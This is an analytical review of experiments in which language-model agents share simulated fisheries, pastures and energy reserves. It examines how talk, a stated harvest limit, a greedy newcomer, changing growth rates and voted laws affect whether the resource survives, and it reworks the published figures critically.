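Only 25 of the 240 runs in the 2024 benchmark lasted all twelve months. To find out what cooperation in GovSim depends on, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion, added a sentence about the safe limit to the agents' memories, and brought a greedy newcomer into the group.

### Taking away the conversation

The researchers removed the discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. They report that agents who cannot talk overuse the resource by 22% (21% in the paper's introduction). These must be percentage points, because in the published tables the average share of individual harvests above the sustainable limit nearly doubles, from about 24% with discussion to about 45% without it.

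| Average of the four models | Over-usage with talk | Over-usage without talk | Survival time with talk | Survival time without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 12% | 27% | 10.1 months | 11.2 months |
| Pasture | 32% | 59% | 5.5 months | 3.4 months |
| River | 27% | 49% | 4.9 months | 3.0 months |

The effect on survival is much less certain. The silent populations lasted only about one month less on average, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11), although the paper's abstract describes successful communication as critical for cooperation. They lasted slightly longer at the lake but less long in the pasture and on the river, where GPT-4o's survival time fell from 9.2 months to 2.4.

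Claude-3 Opus lasted 3.8 months on the river without discussion and 1.0 month with it. In the runs with discussion, the agents used up the river in the first month, before anyone had spoken, so talking can't have caused the collapse. Either the first harvest varies a good deal by chance, or the agents harvest differently when they don't expect a discussion.

Without discussion, GPT-4o agents at the lake exceeded the limit in about a third of their harvests, yet the fish population never collapsed. Smaller catches by other agents, or in other months, presumably made up for the excess. Discussion at the lake therefore mainly makes the harvest steadier, and the strongest models can sustain the fish population without it.

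### What the agents talk about

The surviving populations mostly negotiate, usually over a limit on the catch. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every remark into one of eight types, which they grouped into three. Negotiation, which covers persuasion, seeking consensus and disagreeing, made up 54% of the remarks. Sharing information made up 45%, and "relational" talk 1%. (The paper's introduction gives 62% for negotiation, which matches a plain average of the published figures for each model and scenario.) The sorting is rough. One of the researchers checked 100 remarks and agreed with the model's label for 72.

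In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. They hardly ever used punishment or excuses, both of which fall in the relational category. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

More negotiation did not mean better survival. GPT-4-turbo agents negotiated most in the pasture, in 74% of their remarks, and lost all five runs there. At the lake, they negotiated in 68% of their remarks and survived every run. Survival presumably depends on whether the agents agree on a workable number before the resource runs out. Discussion can turn one agent's number into everybody's limit, but it can do this equally well whether the agent calculated the number or it merely sounded modest.

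### A sentence with the answer in it

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The idea goes back to Kant, and psychologists have found that people reason this way about shared resources. Piatti and colleagues thought it might also help language models foresee the effects of greedy harvesting, so they added one sentence to each agent's memory. After a few words about the current situation, the version for the lake scenario reads, "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month."

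The program replaces F with a number. The paper equates F with f(t), its symbol for the whole group's sustainable yield. But the sentence only makes sense if F is one agent's share of that yield, and the printed river version does contain the number 10. When the lake is full, then, the agents read that the stock will shrink if each of them takes more than ten tons.

The sentence contains no moral language and no request. The number is probably its most useful part, because the program has already done the calculation that most models fail to do or use during the game. The agents also receive the sentence before the first harvest, so they no longer go through January without a limit.

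The program also recalculates F as the stock changes. If the lake starts a month with 80 tons, the number becomes 8. A population that simply obeyed the sentence would seem to have a perfectly fitted norm, even if none of its agents understood why the number had changed.

Piatti and colleagues tested the sentence on fourteen models, leaving out Claude-3 Opus because of the cost. Populations survived all five runs in 12 of the 42 combinations of model and scenario with the sentence, compared with 2 without it. Excluding those 2 combinations, the sentence added an average of 4 months to survival time, 29 units to each agent's total harvest and 24 percentage points to efficiency.

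The sentence extended survival by an average of about six months at the lake, four in the pasture and three on the river. Llama-3-70B populations went from lasting one month to lasting twelve at the lake and on the river, but they still lasted only one month in the pasture, even though every agent had the correct limit in memory. Llama-2-13B populations lasted one month everywhere, with or without the sentence.

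Curvo and colleagues repeated the test at the lake and found the same pattern. Survival time rose from 1 month to 12 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, from 2 months to 12 for both Llama-3 models, and to 6.7 months for Mistral-7B. The two Llama-2 models did not improve. GPT-4o-mini's agents averaged 120 tons each over the year and never exceeded the limit, so every agent must have taken exactly ten tons every month.

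### Is it the number or the moral thought?

The sentence both gives a number and raises the idea of everyone doing the same, so these results cannot show which of the two helps. Researchers could test them separately by giving some agents only the number ("the largest safe catch is ten tons") and asking others only what would happen if everybody took as much as they did.

In the GPT-4o-mini runs by Curvo and colleagues, the agents took exactly the stated amount, ten tons, every month, which hints that the number matters. Considering what would happen if everyone did the same wouldn't by itself have given the agents that figure, though it could have prompted them to calculate it.

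Other researchers have varied the wording in related games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) compares several moral framings, such as green production and privacy protection, with a version that has none. It uses a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, which have no stock to preserve or safe limit to state.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a commons in which four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens. They choose only once, so they have no future stock to protect. Players who each pursue their own payoff would take about 74 tokens in total, and the pool collapses only if the total exceeds 92. Unlike the resource in GovSim, this pool can therefore survive without restraint.

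A different kind of prompt, which states no harvest limit, shows that agents can do without one. *Theory of Scene* ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and allowed no discussion. Before harvesting, each agent was asked to decide whether the work was already divided among the agents or whether they were all drawing on the same thing. It then had to decide whether the task called for joining in, taking turns or splitting something up, and finally take its own part.

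With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the resource lasted an average of 26.5% of the twelve rounds. With the new prompt, it lasted 85.2% on average, and 99% in the lake scenario. The lake populations harvested 550 tons in total, out of a possible 600 if the fish double as in the original game. These averages come from 50 games per scenario, many more than in the earlier studies.

The researchers also removed one step at a time. Without the step about who owns what, survival fell to 58.1%. They explain that the agents then divided the pool's full capacity among themselves instead of the amount it could replace, which is the same mistake as taking 20 tons each in January. With the full prompt, the agents seem to have divided something close to the sustainable yield. They must have either worked it out from the rules or guessed well.

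The three prompts that asked agents to predict what the others would do helped less. The best raised survival to 46.5%, and the worst lowered it to 16.4%. The researchers suggest that an agent that expects its neighbours to harvest has a reason to harvest first, which is the distrust problem described earlier.

### Cautious and exact harvests

Populations that survive every run can behave quite differently. The table shows how many tons each agent in these populations caught at the lake over the year. Each agent could have sustainably caught at most 120 tons.

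| Model | Original study | Original, with the limit stated | Replication | Replication, with the limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 108.8 | 120.0 | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 117.2 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | not tested | 119.4 | 120.0 |

In the replication, GPT-4-turbo's agents harvested exactly the sustainable amount without being told what it was. GPT-4o's agents left about 40% of that amount unharvested, which cost the five of them roughly $243,000 over the year, even though their stated goal was income. When the sentence stated the limit, they harvested nearly the full sustainable amount.

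The GPT-4o agents most likely took so little before because they did not calculate the limit while playing, or did not rely on the result, and settled on a low number that seemed safe. GPT-4o could calculate the limit when asked. The agents may also have kept a margin in case a neighbour overfished, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because the sentence removed almost the whole margin and contains no reassurance about the neighbours. Llama-3-70B's agents also did not act on what the model could calculate, but they erred by taking too much.

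Another possibility is that GPT-4o treats any number in its memory as a target. In that case, the larger harvest shows that it follows instructions well, but is weak evidence of how well it understands the lake.

The exact harvest looks more like the result of a calculation than the cautious one does, but GPT-4-turbo did not produce it every time. Both studies used the same snapshot of the model, and in the original runs its agents averaged about nine tons a month. Piatti and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as overly cautious in discussion because it tended to propose limits below the sustainable one. The same model can evidently be cautious in one set of runs and exact in another.

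### A greedy newcomer

In the surviving populations described so far, every agent had the same instructions. Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a norm survives when someone who never agreed to it joins the group. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months, and in the fourth month a fifth joined them, knowing nothing of what had happened before. Its instructions described a newcomer who just wants to make money, is willing to break the rules, and doesn't care if there are no fish in the future.

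The other four agents also get new instructions, which describe them as locals who learned to fish from their families and care about their village. This gives them a reason for restraint that agents in the standard game don't have, which makes the two games harder to compare.

Across the three scenarios, survival fell from eight runs out of fifteen (53.3%) to five (33.3%). All five lake populations survived, while every pasture and river population collapsed. GPT-4o populations had previously survived only once in the pasture and twice on the river, so the whole drop comes from three runs. The newcomer wasn't responsible for every collapse, because the river populations lasted 3.4 months on average, so at least one must have used up the river before the newcomer's first harvest.

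The reported fall in the average harvest, from 66.0 units per agent to 34.8, is not reliable. Exhausting a full pasture takes more than 95 units, or at least 19 per agent, yet the paper reports an average of 11.5 for the pasture runs. The lake table is also flawed, because it uses GPT-4-turbo's standard results for comparison. The lake populations with a newcomer caught 81 tons per agent, more than the 71.4 tons in GPT-4o's own standard results. If the 81-ton figure is right, the newcomer probably took some of the fish that the cautious villagers would have left, which would help explain why the lake survived.

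A lake population may have to recover from a very large catch, as one printed exchange shows. The group has just caught 80 tons, half of them taken by the newcomer, Luke. When John raises the problem, Luke admits that he was too aggressive and offers to discuss a plan. But the remaining 20 tons only grow to 40, so the limit for the next month is four tons each, and the group would empty the lake if all five took ten.

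A population can survive such a month only by cutting its catch far below the usual level, so a fixed catch would fail. Taking half of the stock would work, as would always leaving 50 tons in the water. A recovery would therefore show only that the agents respond to the size of the stock, not that they have worked out how it grows.

The newcomer also lowers the safe share. Four agents can take 12 tons each from a full lake, but five can take only 10. The published averages combine the months before and after the arrival, so they don't show whether the villagers lowered their own catch in response.

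### How a limit spreads between models

Curvo and colleagues tested a milder disruption, in which one agent runs on a weaker model but has the same instructions as the others. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents gave up its 20-ton catch after the first discussion, and all three runs lasted the year. The harvests and remarks they published from one of these groups show how the new limit spread and that it was wrong at first.

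In January, the four DeepSeek-V3 agents took ten tons each and the GPT-4o-mini agent took 20. That left 40 tons, which would grow to 80. Kate, a DeepSeek-V3 agent, then argued that taking ten tons each would leave 50 tons, which would double to 100. That is true when the lake holds 100 tons, but with 80 tons it would leave only 30. The other three DeepSeek-V3 agents agreed in almost the same words, without noticing the mistake.

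In February, four of the five agents took ten tons each and one took six. The total was 46 tons, but the lake could sustain a harvest of only 40, so the stock fell again, to 68.

The agents had repeated a limit that was correct in January but not in February, as one would expect if they were following a familiar rule without checking it. Taking ten tons each again in March would have left 18 tons, and the fish would have run out in April. Since this group survived the year, its members must have cut their catch further, as Curvo and colleagues say the stronger models did when a collapse threatened.

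The GPT-4o-mini agent apparently copied the ten-ton figure from its neighbours, just as it took the figure from the researchers' sentence in the other experiment. A group can survive if one agent finds a workable limit and the rest copy it. If a group survives for twelve months, that is therefore weak evidence that most of its agents understand the resource.

### One growth rate throughout

The original experiments and the 2025 replication all used a stock that doubles every month. For future work, Piatti and colleagues propose suddenly shrinking the resource, or changing its reproduction rate so that the agents have to adjust their norms together. They add that the simulation is modular, so the growth rule is easy to change.

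Lowering the growth multiplier could reverse the ranking of the models. GPT-4-turbo's agents take exactly ten tons each, which leaves no room for slower growth, whereas the six tons or so that GPT-4o's agents take would be sustainable in a full lake down to a multiplier of about 1.43. If the multiplier dropped to 1.5 and neither population adjusted, GPT-4-turbo's agents would run out of fish in the third month despite their perfect efficiency score, while GPT-4o's would survive the year. At 1.2, GPT-4o's agents would also run out, in the fifth month.

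The runs at a multiplier of 2 can't show whether either population would adjust to a different one. A test of this would also have to leave out the universalization sentence, because otherwise the program would calculate the new limit and give it to the agents.

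## Do agents harvest less when the resource grows back more slowly?

Two experiments each vary only the regeneration rate of the resource. Gupta and colleagues use a lake whose growth rule the agents never see, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use an energy reserve whose next inflow appears in every prompt. Both papers mainly report how long the resource lasted or how far it fell. Neither compares how much the agents chose to harvest at different rates, which would answer the question directly. For one model, however, the published equations are detailed enough to work out that its agents kept taking everything they needed, at every rate, until the reserve was empty.

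### A lake with a hidden growth rule

In each round, each of the ten villagers replies with a single number between 0 and 1, its fishing effort. Its catch is that effort times the current stock times a fixed efficiency. The prompt includes the rules that villagers must eat a certain number of fish a day and die if their payoff turns negative, but not how effort turns into fish or how fast the fish breed. The villagers also see how many fish there are, how hard some of the others fished, and how those others fared.

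After the harvest, an agent can punish another by reducing its payoff. Each agent then rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The agents vote, and the winning policy goes into everyone's next prompt.

The prompts are the same in the harsh lake (r = 0.2) and the rich one (r = 0.6), so an agent cannot know which lake it is fishing until it sees how the stock responds. Average effort should therefore start equal in the two lakes, and any later difference has to come from experience. This tests learning more cleanly than GovSim, where an agent can calculate the limit before it catches anything.

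Because the villagers set effort instead of tons, a fitted norm depends on the share of the fish they can take. If they always leave the best stock of 150 fish, they can take 9% of the fish each round in the harsh lake, where fish grow back more slowly, and 23% in the rich one. The right effort in the harsh lake is therefore about 0.4 times that in the rich one. If 0.6 is ideal in the rich lake, about 0.24 is ideal in the harsh one.

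To tell whether agents reduce their effort in the harsh lake, one would have to compare their effort there with their effort in the rich lake. Comparing catches is not enough, because agents who never change their effort also catch fewer fish in the harsh lake, where they take the same share of a smaller stock. The example norms that Gupta and colleagues print all come from the rich lake, so they don't allow a comparison of effort.

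### How long the villagers lasted

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models in each lake. The villagers began with altruistic maxims, selfish maxims or an even mix of the two, and each combination had ten trials of at most 50 rounds.

In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1's populations lasted significantly longer than those of every other model and often reached the 50-round cap, especially when they began selfish. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off near 30 rounds whatever their starting norms. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between those two and the smaller Qwen3-32B and Llama-4-Scout, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B did worse than all of them.

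The models differed little in the harsh lake, where only Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from GPT-4o. With the three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), populations that started altruistic lasted longer than those that started selfish. With the smaller models, populations collapsed early whether they started altruistic or selfish.

The researchers also ran an analysis of variance for each lake, which divides the differences in survival time among their possible sources.

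| Source of the differences | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the agents use | 6% (p = 0.031) | 28% (p < 0.001) |
| Share of altruistic agents | 2% (p = 0.106) | 2% (p = 0.030) |
| Particular pairings of model and starting norm | 11% (p = 0.012) | 4% (p = 0.449) |
| Everything else | 81% | 66% |

Most of the variation is between runs with the same model and the same kind of start. With ten trials per condition, the analyses could easily miss moderate differences between models, particularly in the harsh lake. Because each lake is analysed separately, neither analysis tests whether the growth rate has an effect, or whether a change in it affects some models more than others.

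Survival time also doesn't show whether a population fished too much or too little, because a run ends either when the stock collapses or when the first villager starves. Gupta and colleagues describe early overuse and then a rapid collapse in the harsh lake, but report that some altruistic populations in the rich lake took too little and starved. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled at a low share of the possible harvest in the rich lake, so starvation probably ended many of their runs as well.

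If norms adjust less than the growth rate requires, we would expect agents to harvest too much at the slow rate and too little at the fast rate. The results show this pattern, but they don't prove the explanation, because different models account for different parts of the pattern. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that most of these populations worked out what their lake could supply.

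Simple programs show a similar reversal. Before using language models, the researchers ran the simulation with rule-based agents, whose efforts and harvest thresholds are numbers that they copy from better-off neighbours. Altruistic groups lasted longest at r = 0.2. At r = 0.6, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones because the altruists starved. So an altruistic start can help when the resource grows back slowly and hurt when it grows back quickly, even if the agents neither understand the resource nor adapt to it.

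DeepSeek-R1 is the model most likely to have learned. In the rich lake, its populations settled by about round 15 to 20 and later tried slightly larger harvests, as a group testing the limit might. The comparison is incomplete without knowing whether the same model also reduced its effort enough in the harsh lake.

### Could anyone have survived the harsh lake?

The harsh lake may have been unable to feed all ten villagers indefinitely. It can do so only if each needs no more than 1.5 fish a round. The prompt has a blank for the daily requirement, but the published table of parameters omits the number used to fill it.

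The villagers only had to last 50 rounds, though, and they could live partly off the initial stock. Suppose the lake starts full and the villagers have no savings. They can catch the original 300 fish plus at most 15 for each of the 49 times the lake regrows, or 1,035 fish. That is about 2.1 per villager per round. If each villager needed more than that, even a perfectly managed population would have died before the end. If each needed 3 fish per round, no norm could have kept them all alive beyond round 19.

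The same calculation for the rich lake gives an upper limit of about 5.0 fish. The food requirement cannot have been much higher than that, because DeepSeek-R1 populations often lasted the full 50 rounds there. It also cannot have been very small, because cautious villagers starved. For most of the wide range of values that remain, the harsh lake could not have supported the villagers.

Gupta and colleagues give one piece of evidence against this, writing that they chose both growth rates because survival at those rates was sensitive to behaviour. But even if a lake's collapse were unavoidable, behaviour would still affect how soon it happened. The smaller models' early collapses may be real failures of restraint, but nobody can say how far they fell short of what was achievable without knowing how much restraint the lake required.

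Punishment makes survival still harder to interpret. In the parameter table, a punished villager loses 10 units of payoff, measured in fish, and the punisher loses nothing. If the language model runs used the same values, one punishment took from a villager almost seven rounds of sustainable income in the harsh lake and a little over two in the rich one. A single penalty could push a poor villager below zero and end the run while plenty of fish remained.

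### Voting and imitation

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the society to see which ones the villagers needed, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in both lakes and with all three kinds of start. In some runs, the villagers could vote on a policy but could not see how their neighbours fared. In others, they could see how their neighbours fared but had no common policy. In the rest, they had neither.

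| What the villagers had | Mean survival time |
|---|---|
| A voted policy and sight of their neighbours | about 23 rounds |
| Only a voted policy | 27.1 rounds |
| Only sight of their neighbours | 17.6 rounds |
| Neither | 16.2 rounds |

The top figure, about 23 rounds for the complete society, is a reconstruction from the overall mean of 20.98 rounds that Gupta and colleagues give. It assumes that every arrangement had the same number of trials.

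Villages with a common policy clearly tend to survive longer. Seeing successful neighbours adds little when there is no vote, and may do harm when there is one. The villager with the highest payoff has often just overfished, so imitating that villager spreads overfishing. The conference version of the paper is milder on this point than the earlier preprint, and reports that imitation alone did comparatively well in some altruistic populations.

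Judging from the reported sample sizes, the significance tests compared each arrangement with a pool that already included it, rather than with the complete society. This understates differences, so the ranking probably holds, but the reported p-values do not test whether adding or removing one mechanism helps.

Populations with selfish starts and only a vote survived 38.2 rounds on average, which implies that the altruistic and mixed populations averaged about 21.5. The selfish populations may have lasted longer because many villagers in the others starved. A vote can restrain people who fish too much, but a group that has agreed to fish modestly has less reason to propose fishing harder. GPT-4o, the more conservative model, also did badly with only a vote, surviving 16.7 rounds against 32.3 for the other two models.

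All these averages combine results from the harsh lake and the rich one. They show that a shared policy keeps villagers alive longer, but they do not show whether voting helps villagers find the policy that suits their lake.

### An energy reserve with a visible inflow

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoid the problem of the unknown requirement by setting demand above or below what the resource can supply. Their four agents are prosumers (households that both produce and use electricity) who share a reserve that starts at 30 kilowatt-hours, half its capacity.

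By day, each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours of surplus, which it can keep in its own battery or give to the reserve. By night it needs 10, of which 3 are flexible and can be switched off. It uses its battery first and can then request the rest from the reserve. Whatever the reserve cannot supply comes from the grid at a high price. An agent that keeps its whole surplus and switches nothing off is 2.75 kilowatt-hours short each night, which makes 11 for the group. (The first night is easier, since the batteries start with some charge.)

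The researchers vary only the regeneration rate, which also changes the reserve's peak inflow. They run each model ten times in each condition. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this.

The agents cannot talk and, unlike the villagers, remember nothing. Each prompt contains the current state of the reserve, the agent's own meters and the expected inflow, but no history. The agents can therefore fit their harvest to the resource only by calculation. The first-round calculation is short. At the slowest regrowth rate, an agent that knows it is one of four can divide the expected inflow of 9.17 by four and see that its share is less than the 2.75 it would like.

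Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score each run by its reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve ends the night below half its capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty at the end of every night. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, applies their published equations to four imaginary agents who keep all their surplus, switch nothing off and always request everything they still need.

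| Regeneration rate | Peak inflow and group demand (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Agents who always meet their demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 13.75 and 11.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.733 | 11.00 and 11.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.667 | 10.00 and 11.0 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.36 |
| 0.611 | 9.17 and 11.0 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.58 |
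| 0.900 | 13.50 and 16.2 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.72 |

All three models preserve the reserve when it can replace what they need and deplete it when it can't. Within each model, every run at a rate of 0.667 has a larger gap than every run at 0.733, so the difference is not plausibly due to chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that overuse begins once demand exceeds peak replacement.

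Agents who always take what they need would produce the same threshold, so the threshold alone is not enough to conclude that agents behave well when the resource is plentiful and become careless when it is scarce.

### Did requests change with the growth rate?

Grok-4.3 agents almost certainly did not harvest less when the resource grew back more slowly. Their gaps matched those of the always-serving agents in all five conditions, and at a rate of 0.667 their ten runs were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the agents had requested even slightly less, the reserve would have stayed up for longer.

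Data on requests are available only for the slowest regrowth rate, as an average over the first twelve rounds. Over those rounds, Grok-4.3 requested 1.11 times the peak inflow, the same as agents would request if they always met their demand.

Grok-4.3's agents did economize eventually. Under the fixed habit, the reserve runs out in round 14, and from then on the group would buy about 110 kilowatt-hours from the grid. Grok-4.3 populations also emptied the reserve in round 14 on average, but they bought only 28 kilowatt-hours. They must have switched off a good deal of flexible demand, mostly after the reserve was gone, since they had been requesting the full amount until then. That was too late to save the reserve, because it does not regrow once it is empty.

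GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite did hold back. Their gaps are smaller than the fixed habit would produce, and at the slowest regrowth rate their reserves lasted on average until rounds 20 and 17, respectively. GPT-5.4-mini's early requests were 1.04 times the peak inflow, about 6% below its full demand. To match the peak inflow, it would have had to cut its demand by about 17%.

Even that 6% may not have been a response to slow growth. GPT-5.4-mini may request slightly less than it needs at every growth rate. The reserve gap would not show this when inflow is plentiful, because it measures only overuse.

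Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's agents requested the most of the three models, 1.48 times the peak inflow, yet their reserve outlasted Grok-4.3's. The rules forbid an agent to request more than it still needs after using its own battery, so Gemini's agents must have kept less of their surplus for themselves. They presumably gave part of it to the reserve by day and requested it back at night. Requests alone therefore do not measure an agent's net take from the commons, and a proper comparison across growth rates would have to subtract contributions.

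Even when inflow exactly equals demand, the pass is narrower than the zeros suggest. Heavy use slowly reduces the reserve's capacity, and with it the peak inflow. Under the fixed habit, the stock is still falling in round 24 and would drop below the halfway mark a few rounds later.

### Was the depletion avoidable?

Yes, and even at the slowest regrowth rate, each agent would have to switch off only about half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 that are flexible, so nobody would have to go without essential power.

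Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues establish this with a computed benchmark. A hypothetical planner sets the same fixed shares for all four agents to contribute, switch off and request. The planner counts a unit of grid power as twice as bad as a unit switched off, and gives each round 0.95 times the weight of the one before. At all four main rates, this policy never lets the reserve finish below half capacity.

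They also calculate what happens when each agent looks after only itself. With the same weight of 0.95 on the next round, selfish agents still preserve the reserve, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. If the weight drops to 0.90, selfish agents deplete the reserve about as far as Grok-4.3 did, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two slow rates. They describe the populations as behaving like "impatient optimisers", but caution that this refers to the path of the reserve and does not measure anything inside the models.

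In the last row of the table, the models no longer resemble an impatient optimizer. The researchers kept regeneration fast, at 0.90, and raised demand to 16.2, so that demand was again 1.2 times the peak inflow. An impatient optimizer should do better here because restraint brings benefits sooner when the reserve recovers quickly, and the benchmark's gap falls to 0.193. The models' gaps instead rose to between 0.630 and 0.717. Grok-4.3 again matches the simple habit of meeting its demand, which explains all of its results without assuming that it weighs the present against the future.

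The instructions may partly explain this behavior. They tell each agent to keep its essential demand served and to limit how much it buys or switches off, so an agent that requests its full need is following instructions. The prompt does warn that heavy use lowers future capacity for everyone, but it describes the inflow as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is true only above half capacity. Below that, the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties, and it stops at zero. An agent that believed the description would expect a depleted reserve to refill faster, and without memory it could not learn otherwise by watching the reserve.

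Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list possible causes that include partial understanding of renewal, limited planning and failure to coordinate, but say their experiment cannot distinguish them. Adding the correct growth rule to the prompt would be an easy way to test how much the misleading sentence matters.

### More reasoning

Letting the models reason for longer before they answer gave the most encouraging result. At the slowest regrowth rate, it cut Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, far more than chance would explain. The changes for GPT-5.4-mini (0.394 to 0.463) and Grok-4.3 (0.576 to 0.581) were not statistically significant, and Grok-4.3 apparently made the same request even after reasoning for longer.

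Gemini-3.1-flash-lite may have used the extra reasoning to detect that the inflow was too small and cut its requests to match, or it may have become more frugal in general. The researchers ran the high-effort check only at the slowest rate, so they can't tell which happened. Running the same check in the abundant condition would show whether the model still takes its full share there.

These are small, inexpensive models from 2026, and larger ones may well do better. The villagers' experiment is weak evidence for this, since the model that did best in the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before answering.

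### Other simulations

Other experiments may also have varied growth between runs, which is easy to do in simulations of this kind. *MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) adapts an older pasture simulation so that language models decide whether three herders add cows, remove them or leave their herds as they are. Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced four recurring kinds of collapse. The timing of these collapses depended on how much the agents remembered, whether they could communicate, and how the developers had trained the model. Tuoti does not mention varying how fast the grass grows in the published description.

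## Do agents rewrite their rules when the resource shrinks during a run?

In the lake and energy experiments above, the growth rate stayed the same from the first round to the last, so no group had to abandon a norm that had been working. That is harder than finding the right norm at the start. Every agent has the old limit in its memory, everybody has agreed to it, and so far it has kept the fish alive. Somebody has to notice that it has stopped working, propose another and persuade the rest before the stock runs out. (The greedy newcomer described earlier changed the group, but the lake stayed the same.)

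In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm shrinks the lake while the agents are fishing it to test whether they rewrite their rules. His simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, lets them pass binding laws. It records both what they proposed and what they agreed to, which helps separate groups that missed the change from groups that saw it but could not agree.

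### A lake that holds fewer fish

Five agents fish for up to twelve months, and the fish they leave double each month, as in the original game. But each agent now needs seven tons a month. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. In two of the three lakes, the capacity also falls by up to 15 tons a month until it reaches a new floor.

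| Lake | Final capacity | Final sustainable yield | Need of five agents | Agents the final yield can feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 50 | 35 | All five |
| Declining | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | Four |
| Harshest | 56 | 28 | 35 | Exactly four |

In the declining lake, all five agents can still get through the year if they save. If the capacity falls from 100 tons to 85, 70 and then 65, and the group takes half of it each month, the catches are 50, 42.5 and 35 tons, then 32.5 for nine months. These total 420 tons, exactly what five agents need for a year. They save 22.5 tons in the first two months and use up the last of it in the twelfth.

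A group that knew the lake was about to shrink could do slightly better by fishing harder at first and saving the surplus. If the lake will soon hold only 85 tons, leaving 42.5 is enough to refill it, so the group can take 57.5 tons in the first month instead of 50. Any more fish left in the water would have no room to multiply.

Because the fish still double, taking half the stock stays close to the right harvest in all three lakes. If each agent kept taking ten tons, either shrinking lake would be empty within four or five months. The experiment can therefore identify agents that keep to a fixed catch, but not agents that have only learned the phrase "take half".

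### Laws written as programs

After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law as a short Python function. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury and who belongs to the group. The program runs each proposed law on a copy of the game and gives the agent that wrote it up to two chances to fix errors. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. If a majority approves, the law runs every month until the agents repeal or amend it.

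*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts explicit rules, which are precise but rigid, with social norms, which cover more situations and which members enforce as they go. A law that sets the limit at ten tons is rigid in this way, but a law can also tie the limit to the lake's current capacity, so that the limit adjusts without anyone having to notice that the lake has changed.

Rehm tested eight models, mostly small or mid-sized, from four companies. In each lake, each model played five runs with laws and five without. Agents without laws could still talk.

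### How many groups survived

Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that last all twelve months without any agent starving. Agents the group voted out do not count as starved, so a run can pass with only one agent left.

| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Harshest | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Harshest, agents reason at length | not tested | 27.5% |
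| Harshest, one agent decides alone | not tested | 15.0% |
| Harshest, treasury starts with 100 tons | not tested | 27.5% |

Each percentage covers 40 runs, so 2.5% is one run. The improvement in the standard lake has a p-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made, so it could be chance. Almost half of the net gain comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups lost the lake after 2.6 months on average without laws but survived four out of five runs with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successful runs to one.

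Laws hardly helped once the lake shrank. Only one group with laws, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 group, succeeded in the harshest lake, and it did so by removing four of its five members under a law. One of those four had written the law, and three of them had voted for it.

### Did the agents notice?

The proposals suggest that many agents did rewrite their rules as the resource shrank. Across the three lakes, agents in the main experiment proposed 2,171 valid laws and enacted 531. The table shows how the mix of laws changed. "Welfare" covers laws that share out resources, and the last two columns cover laws that can remove members.

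| Lake | Catch limits, share of proposals | Catch limits approved | Welfare, share of proposals | Welfare approved | Removal, share of proposals | Removal approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54% | 34.9% | 29% | 23.5% | 14% | 2.6% |
| Declining | 45% | 38.1% | 25% | 18.1% | 29% | 2.5% |
| Harshest | 39% | 32.9% | 36% | 27.3% | 23% | 3.4% |

When the lake shrank, agents proposed fewer catch limits and more removals, but approval of removals barely changed. Rehm concludes that the groups failed in voting on proposals rather than in drafting them, which looks right for most of the models.

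GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano never proposed removing anyone in the main experiment, and Nano made only nine proposals of any kind in its fifteen runs. Their groups may have failed because no agent proposed an adequate response. An agent can also notice that fish are scarce without noticing that the lake has shrunk, since an overfished standard lake also runs low. Agents proposed 117 removals even on the standard lake, which could feed everybody.

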